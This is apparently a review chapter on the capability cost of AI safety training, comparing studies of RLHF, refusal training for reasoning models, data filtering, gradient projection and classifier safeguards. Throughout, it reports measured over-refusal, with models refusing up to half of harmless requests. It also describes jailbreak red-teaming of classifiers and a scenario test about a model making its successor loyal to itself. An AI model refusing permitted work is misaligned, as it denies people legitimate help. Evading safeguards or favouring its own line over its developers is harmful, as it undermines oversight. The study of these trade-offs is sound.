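Capability tests also miss when a model has started to refuse harmless requests, because mathematics problems and exam questions seldom look dangerous. Over-refusal tests such as XSTest use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, like asking how to kill a frozen computer program. A model will refuse more of these than of ordinary requests, so the results are better for comparing versions of a model than for predicting how often it will refuse customers.

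### Early results on chat models

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made one of the first measurements of safety training's effect on capability in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their simplest method, which needed no retraining, was to put 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each test question and compare the scores with and without this prompt. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it caused a small loss at every size. Fine-tuning the models to behave as if the prompt were there had the same effect. These are mild interventions, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger ones might reduce capability more.

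InstructGPT was a stronger test. After training on human feedback, its scores fell on reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing some pretraining into the same stage, although reading and translation still lagged behind GPT-3. People preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time on requests like those OpenAI's customers sent, so benchmark scores fell even as the model became much more useful to its intended users. The losses also came more from teaching the model to follow instructions than from making it safe, because Ouyang and colleagues let InstructGPT comply with harmful requests.

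Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low "alignment tax", meaning little loss of capability from alignment training. If an aligned model is worse at tasks people care about, people have an incentive to use an unaligned one.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models for harmlessness as well as helpfulness. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, language and commonsense reasoning. The training lowered this average for small models and raised it for the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. This is the main evidence for an alignment bonus, a gain in capability from such training. Bai and colleagues concluded that studies of small models alone could mislead people about large ones.

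The bonus appeared when the prompt contained only the question. When it also contained a few solved examples, the large models did about as well with the training as without it. The comparison with examples is fairer because capability means performance under the best use. By that standard, the training didn't make the large models less capable, but it probably gave them no new abilities either. It made their existing abilities easier to use, which still helps customers who don't write elaborate prompts.

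Size may not fully explain the difference. Bai and colleagues collected their human feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training material was closer to what the largest model would have written than to what a small model would have. The same idea appears in research on reasoning models.

Bai and colleagues also varied how strongly they trained for safety, but only for the preference models, which predict raters' choices. Increasing the weight on harmlessness tenfold reduced accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in the smallest preference model and 1.5% in the largest. Larger models were apparently better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

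They attribute over-refusal to how easy refusing is to learn. To score well on harmful requests, a model only has to recognise them and reply that it can't answer, while being helpful takes more skill. An early version of their assistant therefore had very high harmlessness scores but was not very helpful. Their data collection made this worse because raters had picked the more harmful of two answers, which taught the model what to avoid but not how to turn down a request well. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

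Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked this tax during training. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Commonsense reasoning improved at first and then declined, so testing that skill alone could have shown a gain or a loss, depending on when training stopped.

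Lin and colleagues then drew a frontier without further training. They averaged the model's parameters from before and after training on human feedback, in different proportions, and tested each mixture. The mixtures gave a better trade-off than nearly all the other methods they tried. In a later test on Zephyr-7B-β, a finished open model, a refined version of this averaging slightly improved reading, translation, commonsense reasoning and the model's win rate against GPT-4. The released model was therefore not on its own frontier, and its training had reduced capability more than necessary.

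### A large loss in reasoning models

The best-known evidence of a large capability loss from safety training comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, with five passes through 1,000 harmful requests paired with model refusals. They compared two sets of refusals. In DirectRefusal, the written reasoning is always "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it responds.

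The study measured capability on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and general mathematics (MATH500). To measure safety, it used 1,000 new harmful questions and had a second model judge the answers.

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
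| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training with SafeChain roughly halved the model's harmful answers and lowered its capability score by seven points. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the score by 31 points, more than the model had gained from reasoning training. Training with DirectRefusal took only ten minutes on eight chips.

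Two other reasoning models built from the same original model also lost accuracy on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered one model's score by only one point, but it lowered LIMO's by eight, while LIMO's harmful answers rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%. SafeChain therefore made LIMO worse at reasoning without making it safer.

Huang and colleagues did not test over-refusal. In one of their examples, a user asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. The automated judge marked the correct answer as harmful and the DirectRefusal version's refusal as harmless. Someone learning Spanish would have counted the refusal as a failure, so the safety gain in the table probably includes some lost usefulness.

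### How much depends on the training recipe

The order of training explains part of the result. Reasoning training had raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, a side effect that *ThinkSafe* (2026) also describes. The safety training that followed had to undo this damage, and it included no reasoning problems to keep the model practised in that skill. Developers can combine the two kinds of training. Huang and colleagues note that the final stage of training for DeepSeek's R1 model aimed to make it more helpful and harmless while also improving its reasoning.

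Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the wording of the refusals caused the loss in accuracy. They had s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same series, rephrase the DirectRefusal reasoning and answers in its own words, then trained it on the rephrased version. Average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with the original wording, but only to 48.7% with the model's own. The share of safe answers rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original wording and to 96.3% with the model's own. Most of the lost accuracy came from training the model to imitate an unfamiliar style, and relatively little from teaching it to refuse.

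A larger model lost less, as the earlier research suggested it would. On the three tests that Xie and colleagues gave to both sizes, training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 47 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 26. The larger model still lost far more than Bai and colleagues' big chat models, so small size alone can't explain the reasoning results.

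The amount of safety data also affects how much capability is lost. As Xie and colleagues increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. The first ten examples raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, and going from ten to 1,000 added only ten more percentage points. A developer who tested only the model trained on the full dataset would miss versions trained on fewer examples, which might be slightly less safe but much more capable.

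A model trained on few examples may still refuse many harmless requests. Xie and colleagues compared DirectRefusal with two other sets of roughly 1,000 examples, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, which teach the model to reason about whether a request is harmful. They ran XSTest on all the resulting models. BeaverTails is the set of harmful questions that Huang and colleagues used.

| Safety data | Reasoning accuracy | Safe answers, three tests | Harmful answers on BeaverTails | Harmless requests not refused |
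|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% | 55.1% | 100.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 98.4% | 17.1% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 98.4% | 40.0% | 81.2% |

STAR-1 causes the smallest capability loss but makes the model refuse half of the harmless requests. R1-ACT makes it refuse far fewer, but the capability loss is more than twice as large, and the model still gives many harmful answers on BeaverTails. None of the three is best on every measure, so a developer has to decide which failures matter most for its product. When the model was trained on only ten examples from R1-ACT, all of them harmful requests, the share of harmless requests it didn't refuse fell to 43.8%, evidently because it had learned to refuse without learning which requests to refuse.

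The tax can also disappear. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on the same STAR-1 data. Its score on the AttaQ safety test doubled, from 0.37 to 0.76, while its average over four reasoning tests stayed at 54.5%. Xie and colleagues had measured a 17-point tax for STAR-1 on a model of the same size. Both teams went through the data five times, but Jia and colleagues changed the parameters in steps a tenth as large. They also allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, where Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000. STAR-1's wording came from DeepSeek-R1, so it would have been closer to their model's own. Any of these differences could have contributed. The 17-point result therefore can't be generalized to every use of STAR-1, or to safety training as a whole.

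Jia and colleagues then replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, using a second model to reward the better answers. With the same requests, the safety score rose to 0.78 and average reasoning accuracy to 55.9%. On Qwen3-8B, another reasoning model, safety rose from 0.73 to 0.81 and reasoning from 67.7% to 68.5%. Reasoning gains of about a point are too small to show that safety training improves reasoning, but a loss like the one Huang and colleagues found would have been obvious. However, Jia and colleagues didn't test over-refusal, and one of their two safety tests scores a model by how often it refuses.

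These experiments show that careless safety training can ruin a reasoning model, but that better methods can make it safer with almost no loss of capability. They are weaker evidence about leading commercial models, because the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters in the reasoning experiments and eight billion in the reinforcement learning experiments.

### The trade-off as an angle

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) derives the shape of the frontier geometrically. It treats the activations at one layer of a model as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and safety training as a shift of that point. Shifting the point in one direction makes the model safer, and shifting it in another makes the model more capable. Two arrows of length 1, with an angle α between them, represent these directions. The shift can be at most B long, because training methods commonly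 penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point.

Only the part of the shift that lies in the same plane as the two arrows affects either score. Draw the capability arrow along the horizontal axis of that plane. A shift of x to the right and y upwards then changes capability by x, so ΔC = x. The safety arrow points to (cos α, sin α), so the same shift changes safety by

ΔS = x cos α + y sin α

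For any given change in capability, safety is highest when y is as large as the limit allows, which is √(B² − x²). The frontier is therefore

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

The largest possible safety gain is B. The developer reaches it by moving straight along the safety arrow, which changes capability by B cos α. With B set to 1, three angles give these results:

| Angle | Largest safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at the full safety gain | Young's tax rate |
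|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.87 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

At 120°, safety and capability conflict. The developer can still gain 0.87 in safety without losing capability, but gaining the last 0.13 lowers capability by 0.5. At 60°, they reinforce each other, and a developer who pursues safety alone also gains 0.5 in capability.

The last column doesn't distinguish these cases because Young defines the tax rate as cos² α, and squaring removes the minus sign. Young also describes an angle of zero as an unavoidable trade-off, but at that angle the formula becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. They conflict at 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC. Young does allow for a "negative tax" elsewhere in the paper, and the frontier itself is correct. Anyone who uses the theory should report cos α with its sign.

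Young also predicts that part of the tax will shrink as models grow. In a small model, unrelated skills share limited space, so safety and capability directions may overlap by accident. For two random directions in a space with d dimensions, the squared overlap averages 1/d. With 100 unrelated capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, the combined tax rate would average about 2.4%, and it would be lower in a larger model. Some overlap would remain between related skills. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may draw on the same understanding of a reader as manipulation.

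Researchers could test this by measuring how much capability safety training removes on one task across a family of models of increasing size. If the loss keeps shrinking as models grow, the overlap was accidental, but if it levels off, bigger models won't remove it. Bai and colleagues saw losses only in small models, which is consistent with an accidental overlap but also with other explanations.

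The paper contains no new experiments, and Young accepts that the earlier findings it explains also fit other theories. Its formulas assume that safety and capability correspond to straight directions, that training moves the model only a short way, and that the right safety direction is already known. They describe average behaviour, so they don't cover attackers who search for the worst case. With the original DirectRefusal data, Xie and colleagues' smaller model fell from 81% to 10% on MATH500, so it probably moved too far for the theory to apply.

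### Telling a loss from noise

Many reported taxes are only a point or two, which can easily be chance. Suppose a model solves 80% of 1,000 tasks before safety training and 78.5% after it. If the two runs used separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.785 × 0.215/1,000) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The fall of 1.5 points is smaller than one standard error. The usual 95% range, about two standard errors either way, runs from a loss of five points to a gain of two. It would take about 5,800 tasks per run for a fall of 1.5 points to equal two standard errors.

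Giving both versions the same tasks usually makes a change in capability easier to detect, because the tester can ignore every task on which the versions agree. Suppose the new version fails 25 tasks that the old one solved and solves 10 that the old one failed. The net loss is 15 tasks, with a standard error of about √(25 + 10), or 5.9 tasks, so the fall is 2.5 standard errors and unlikely to be luck. With 115 losses and 100 gains, the net loss would be the same, but the standard error would be 14.7 tasks and the result would be inconclusive. Researchers should therefore publish results for each task as well as the totals.

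Some of the reasoning tests are very small. AIME24 has 30 questions, so the ten-point drop with SafeChain in the *Safety Tax* experiment amounts to three questions. GPQA has 198, so the one-point drop with SafeChain in one of the other models amounts to two. The 23-point drop on GPQA with DirectRefusal is nearly five standard errors even if the runs are treated as unpaired, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

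Standard errors of this kind measure only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Askell and colleagues found that small changes in the format of the Lambada test altered scores by much more than their alignment prompt did. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) warns that when the best models' scores are close together, differences in prompts or testing procedure can shift scores by as much as the gaps between models. A test that is too easy can also hide a real loss of capability, because the model may solve nearly every task both with and without safety training.

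The two studies of s1.1-32B show how large these other differences can be. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both trained the model on DirectRefusal, and they report the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. Yet on MATH500, Huang's team measured a loss of 43 points and Xie's team a loss of 18. Sampling error on 500 questions is far too small to explain that gap. Researchers should repeat the training several times and test every version under more than one set of conditions before they treat a capability loss as a property of a safety method.

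## Choosing safety methods that cost little capability

A developer can make a model safer by changing its training data, its post-training or the way it reasons about rules, or by putting safeguards around it. The 31-point loss that Huang and colleagues measured came from one crude kind of post-training, and several other methods reduce capability far less.

### Training data

A model that never learned dangerous biology can't explain it from memory. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their filter flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents pass this step. A small classifier then checks the flagged documents and rejects those that look dangerous. Filtering uses less than 1% as much computing power as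 training. For most of the text in their experiments, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total, as a precaution.

The filtered models were tested on the biology part of WMDP, excluding questions that models could answer without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest option gets 46% of the original questions right. When the filtered models couldn't compare the options side by side, they did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of capability outside biology.

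Filtering is most useful when outsiders have the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects. Further training on harmless encyclopedia text soon undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' performance on those subjects. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of dangerous biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences withstood. A determined attacker could still manage that much training, but O'Brien and colleagues think collecting the text would be harder, since building the WMDP data cost more than $200,000.

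Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information. A filtered model could answer questions about a relevant paper when given its abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. A company that keeps its weights private can use this weakness to restore the missing knowledge for vetted researchers, by giving them a database of the filtered material.

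Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or compliant. Earlier attempts to remove toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to jailbreak.

To improve a model's behaviour, adding good examples to its training text may work better than removing bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared models of the same size trained with different amounts of writing about AI. Each model chose between two actions in thousands of invented scenarios, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding synthetic stories and articles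 about well-behaved AI, about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%. In scenarios that the added documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

After post-training, the model with the added documents still chose badly less often than the ordinary one, 9% of the time compared with 34%, when both had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training worked nearly as well, so developers don't have to train a new model from scratch.

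Average capability fell by two to four points. The versions given the documents late in training lost six points on the MMLU exam questions, although the paper's text describes MMLU as largely unchanged. Tice and colleagues could do only one training run of each kind, so some of the loss may be chance. The safety result is weak for different reasons: another AI model wrote the questions, and picking the better of two described actions is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Tice and colleagues chose this format because their models were too weak for realistic agent tests.

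### Post-training that protects existing skills

Each step of safety training moves the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces its error on safety examples. That direction may also damage other skills. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, remove the part of each step that would affect skills they want to protect:

1. Collect a small set of ordinary examples for each skill. The main experiments protected helpfulness and truthfulness, and 100 to 200 examples of each were enough.
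2. For each set, calculate the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest.
3. Convert these gradients into directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and drop near-duplicates.
4. Calculate the safety gradient for the next batch and subtract the part that lies along each protected direction.
5. Update the model with what is left, and recalculate the protected directions every few steps, because they shift as the model changes.

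With one protected direction u and a safety gradient s, the corrected gradient is

s′ = s − (s · u)u

where s · u is the dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

In a toy model with two parameters, suppose the gradient for the protected skill is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The safety gradient is (−5, 0). Training moves against the gradient, so a step size of 0.01 changes the parameters by (0.05, 0). Error on the protected skill rises by about 3 × 0.05, or 0.15, while error on the safety examples falls by 5 × 0.05, or 0.25.

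The dot product of s and u is −3, so the corrected gradient is (−5, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−3.2, 2.4). The parameters now change by (0.032, −0.024). Error on the protected skill changes by 3 × 0.032 − 4 × 0.024 = 0, and error on the safety examples still falls by 0.16. The model keeps 64% of the safety progress and, to a first approximation, loses none of the skill.

That approximation holds only for small steps, and only for the skills the developer chose to protect. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that safety training lowered the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Protecting helpfulness alone recovered only a little of that loss, while protecting truthfulness recovered nearly all of it.

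In their fullest test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the safety score rose from 45% to 96% with ordinary training and to 97% with the correction. The score for following instructions fell from 64% to 52% with ordinary training but stayed at 64% with the correction. The correction did worse on MMLU, where the score fell by 2.9 points, compared with 1.4 with ordinary training. Across the six tests outside safety, the average loss was 5.1 points with ordinary training and 1.9 with the correction.

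The paper's headline figure, an "average gain" that rose from 34.0% to 42.7%, makes the correction look better than this. The figure averages percentage changes over ten tests, so a small change in a very low score can raise it a lot. SimpleQA's rise from 0.5% to 3.0% accounts for 7.5 of the 8.7 points.

The correction raised training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes in one comparison. The usual remedy, mixing in a large set of general examples, took over four hours. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested models of up to eight billion parameters against one automated jailbreak method, which succeeded less often on the corrected models.

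### Safety examples in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues had a model rephrase its safety examples, keeping the original whenever the new version ran too long or commented on the task instead of doing it. The method helped less with better data, raising average reasoning accuracy after safety training from 21% to 42% on R1-ACT but only from 41% to 44% on STAR-1. Even the best result, with DirectRefusal, left the model nine points below its original score.

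*ThinkSafe* has the model write the training examples from scratch. The researchers put an instruction before each harmful request saying that it is harmful and that the model should refuse. The model then reasons about the request and refuses, which it often wouldn't have done without the instruction. It answers harmless requests normally. A separate safety classifier filters out unsafe answers, and the researchers train the model on the rest, leaving out the added instruction.

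For Qwen3-8B, harmful answers on the HarmBench test fell from 35% to 9%, and average reasoning accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. Across seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, reasoning accuracy fell by at most one point. Refusals of harmless requests on XSTest rose in six of the seven, but by no more than two points. Training on examples written by another model reduced reasoning accuracy much more, even when that model was about the same size. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points after training on examples from a small DeepSeek model.

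The model's own wording probably explains only part of why the losses were small. In the same experiments, training Qwen3-8B on DirectRefusal data raised its reasoning accuracy by two points. Every method in the comparison trained a small add-on and left the model's original parameters unchanged, whereas Xie and colleagues changed all the parameters. Training only an add-on may have protected reasoning, whatever the examples said. But DirectRefusal made Qwen3-8B refuse 38% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for ThinkSafe, so the examples clearly affect over-refusal.

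One classifier, Llama Guard 3, both selected ThinkSafe's training examples and flagged the harmful answers in its tests. If the classifier fails to recognize some kinds of harmful answers, training could teach the model to give them, and the tests would miss them. The attacks also came from fixed sets, so nobody tried to adapt them to the new model.

### Reasoning about the rules

Reasoning models can reason about whether a request breaks the rules. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o1 model to do this. OpenAI first trained the model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gave the model the relevant safety policy along with each request, collected answers whose reasoning referred to the policy, and trained the model on those answers without the policy in the prompt. This taught the model both the rules and how to apply them. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement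 learning to reward good use of the rules, as judged by another model that had access to them.

According to OpenAI, o1 was better than GPT-4o and rival models at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. This is plausible because a model that can take a rule's purpose into account can better distinguish a request about killing a computer program from one about killing a person. But o1 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much that training contributed to the improvement or whether it reduced capability.

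Shanghai AI Lab (2025) makes a similar claim in *SafeWork-R1*, presenting its model as a step towards its AI-45° proposal that safety and capability should advance together. The lab trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which handles text and images, in four stages, using separate models to judge the safety, values and knowledge in its answers. The finished model improved on the original by an average of 46.5% on safety tests and 13.5% on seven general tests. But the first stage taught the model to reason at length, and later stages rewarded knowledge as well as safety, so the lab would have to repeat the process without the safety rewards to find out whether the safety training helped or hurt general ability.

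*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it reports over-refusal separately. It rewards the model for recognising danger in its reasoning, keeping both reasoning and answer harmless, making the two agree, and offering useful advice when it refuses. It also trains the model on mathematics and code at the same time, and corrects the safety gradient only when that gradient conflicts with the one for reasoning. In the toy example, a safety gradient of (5, 0) would have improved the protected skill as well. The method of Sun, Zhang and colleagues would remove that benefit, which *SAVeR²* keeps.

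On a DeepSeek reasoning model with seven billion parameters, these were the results for safety and over-refusal:

| Version | Safe answers to harmful requests and jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 52% | 5% |
| After training without harmless examples | 99% | 48% |
| After training with harmless examples | 96% | 22% |

The safety method reduced jailbreak success but increased over-refusal. Adding harmless examples cut over-refusal by more than half and lowered safety by three points, but the model still refused over four times as many suspicious-looking harmless requests as it did before the safety method was applied. The paper's claim of "significantly lower over-refusal rates" is true only compared with most other safety methods.

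Average capability on the seven-billion-parameter model fell by 0.7 points. One coding score fell by six points, but judging by the scores, the test had about 166 problems, so the difference is ten problems and could easily be chance. Unusually, *SAVeR²* also covers a model with 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1, whose score for the safety of its written reasoning rose from 38% to 73%. The only capability score reported alongside it, MMLU, fell by 1.3 points.

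### Safeguards outside the model

Like CaMeL, the defence against prompt injection, a classifier that screens conversations leaves the model unchanged. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks the user's request and one that checks the model's answer as it is generated. Anthropic wrote down which content to allow and which to block, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. The system increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

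*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the computation the system needs by checking most conversations only lightly. A probe, a simple formula applied to activations the model has already computed, screens every conversation with almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5% of them to a full classifier, which evaluates the request and answer together, and the system combines the two scores. A false alarm from the probe therefore leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

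The new system uses 3.5% as much computing power as Cunningham and colleagues' version of the old one. If the old one added 23% to the computing power needed, the new one adds about 0.8%. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. Those refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the full classifiers did. Chemists may therefore be refused far more often than novelists.

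People paid to break the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it. They found one serious weakness, and no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Attackers had found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the improvement in robustness is less certain than the saving in computing power. These attackers could adapt to what they saw, which makes this a harder test than the fixed test sets in most of the post-training studies. It wasn't the hardest possible test, because experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

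Classifiers can only block subjects their developer lists, which in these tests were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do nothing to stop a model from pursuing the wrong goals in another field.

### The methods side by side

Each row gives the size of the model that produced its figures. The tests differ from row to row, so readers can't use the safety columns to rank the methods.

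| Method | Model | Safety result | Capability change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 6.9 billion parameters | Withstood 10,000 steps of hostile training | None apparent outside biology | Fails when someone supplies the missing facts |
| Alignment pretraining | 6.9 billion | Bad choices: 45% to 9% | −2 to −4 points | Tested on simple two-way choices |
| Gradient projection | 7 billion | Safety score: 45% to 97% | −1.9 points | Protects only the chosen skills |
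| Rephrased examples | 7 billion | Safe answers: 38% to 96–98% | −9 to −16 points | Large loss of reasoning |
| ThinkSafe | 8 billion | Harmful answers: 35% to 9% | +2.3 points | One classifier filters and marks |
| Deliberative alignment | o1, size undisclosed | Better than GPT-4o on jailbreaks and over-refusal | No matched comparison | Effect of the method unknown |
| SafeWork-R1 | 72 billion | 46.5% average improvement | 13.5% average improvement | Safety and reasoning training mixed |
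| SAVeR² | 7 billion | Safe answers: 52% to 96% | −0.7 points | Refuses 22% of suspicious-looking harmless requests |
| Newer constitutional classifiers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts | Model unchanged; 0.05% of traffic refused | Covers only listed subjects |

Most of the precise capability figures come from models that are tiny by current standards. Larger models lost less capability in some of the earlier studies, so the loss may shrink with scale, but the 1.3-point drop on DeepSeek-R1 is a reason not to assume so.

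### A worked choice

Suppose a company has already pretrained a model and will offer it only through its own service. It can accept losing at most one point on its average capability score and using at most 5% more computing power to train or run the model.

The original constitutional classifiers use more computing than the limit allows. Rephrased examples and alignment pretraining both had measured capability losses above the one-point limit, but the company could reconsider alignment pretraining if repeated runs showed a smaller loss.

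Gradient projection is harder to judge. It lengthened safety training by about 60%, but that adds only 1.2% to total computing power if safety training accounts for 2% of it. The full version lost 1.9 points. A version trained only on pairs of answers lost about half a point, but its StrongREJECT score reached only 73%. *SAVeR²* meets the capability limit at seven billion parameters but misses it on the only test reported for the largest model. Its over-refusal would also annoy customers.

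That leaves ThinkSafe and the newer classifiers. ThinkSafe trains the model to refuse ordinary harmful requests, and took about three hours for the smallest model, including writing the examples. The classifiers guard against determined attackers in the most dangerous fields and add roughly 0.8% to running costs. The company should start with both. Filtering the data of a model it has already trained would mean training it again, which would roughly double the training cost, but filtering the data for its next model would add less than 1%.

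None of these studies tested this pair together, and ThinkSafe's results cover only models of up to eight billion parameters, so the company has to measure the capability loss itself. Suppose the model's result changes after safety training on 10% of tasks. With n tasks, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.1/n), which is half a percentage point for 4,000 tasks. If the measured loss is zero, the 95% range just excludes a loss of one point. If the measured loss is half a point, the company needs about 16,000 tasks to exclude a one-point loss with the same confidence. It should also count how often the model refuses customers' harmless requests, and pay skilled attackers to try to break the finished system.

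If the company planned to publish the weights, the classifiers would be useless, and further training could remove the effects of ThinkSafe. Filtering would then be the best of these options, and the company would have to choose it before pretraining began.

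## Reaching a verdict when the markers disagree

A training method can improve one marker at the expense of another without reducing capability. Stanford HAI lists such conflicts among the main findings of its 2026 chapter on responsible AI, and reports that techniques for improving one property "consistently degraded others". The results of the three studies it relies on are more mixed than that.

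In *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers to label people in photographs as male or female. They used four datasets, changed the training to improve one property at a time, and measured the effect on the others.

| Change to training | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Privacy | Explainability, fairness, accuracy |
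| Fairness training | Fairness, only in the most biased models | Otherwise fairness, explainability, robustness |
| Local gradient alignment, meant to keep explanations stable when a picture changes slightly | Explainability, robustness | Fairness, privacy, accuracy |
| More varied training pictures | Robustness, explainability, accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |

Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, caused the largest loss of accuracy, up to 33 percentage points in some configurations according to Stanford HAI. No method improved all four properties, but using more varied pictures came close and also made the classifiers more accurate.

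Stanford HAI also cites Cecchini and colleagues, who scored 11 language models. GPT-4 was the most robust and the most accurate, but Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output, scoring 0.98 out of 1. Mistral 7B was robust but scored only 0.39 at avoiding toxic output. The ranking therefore depends on the marker, but because these models differ in many ways, the study can't establish that making a model more robust makes it more toxic.

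The third study concerns federated learning, in which institutions such as hospitals train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of records. *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Wasif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 institutions, using data that included 4,320 brain scans for detecting Alzheimer's disease and 284,807 card payments. It defined fairness as how evenly the model performed across institutions. According to Stanford HAI, stronger privacy protection lowered accuracy on the scans by 14.8 points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data, which are less able to absorb the added noise.

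Two methods that encrypt the updates kept performance more even but needed two to three times as much computing power. Encryption also serves a different purpose, since it hides the updates from the other participants but doesn't limit what the finished model reveals about a patient.

The conflict also ran in the other direction. When Wasif and colleagues gave more weight to the institutions that the model served worst, accuracy fell and privacy leakage rose. On the card payments, accuracy hardly changed under any privacy method, but accuracy is a poor measure here because only 0.172% of the payments were fraudulent. A model that approved every payment would be 99.8% accurate.

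*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews every pairing of fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty measurement. It finds that improving one often harms another, and argues that researchers should therefore assess them all together.

### Training that people like

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested four language models with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters before and after training on human preferences. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The models first imitated answers that people had preferred, then learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These are the average changes:

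| Property | Test | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognising that an action is wrong | Missed cases fell from 57% to about 39% |
| Toxicity | Completing sentences that invite abuse | No clear change |
| Privacy | Keeping a secret the user has just shared | Leakage rose by 12% |
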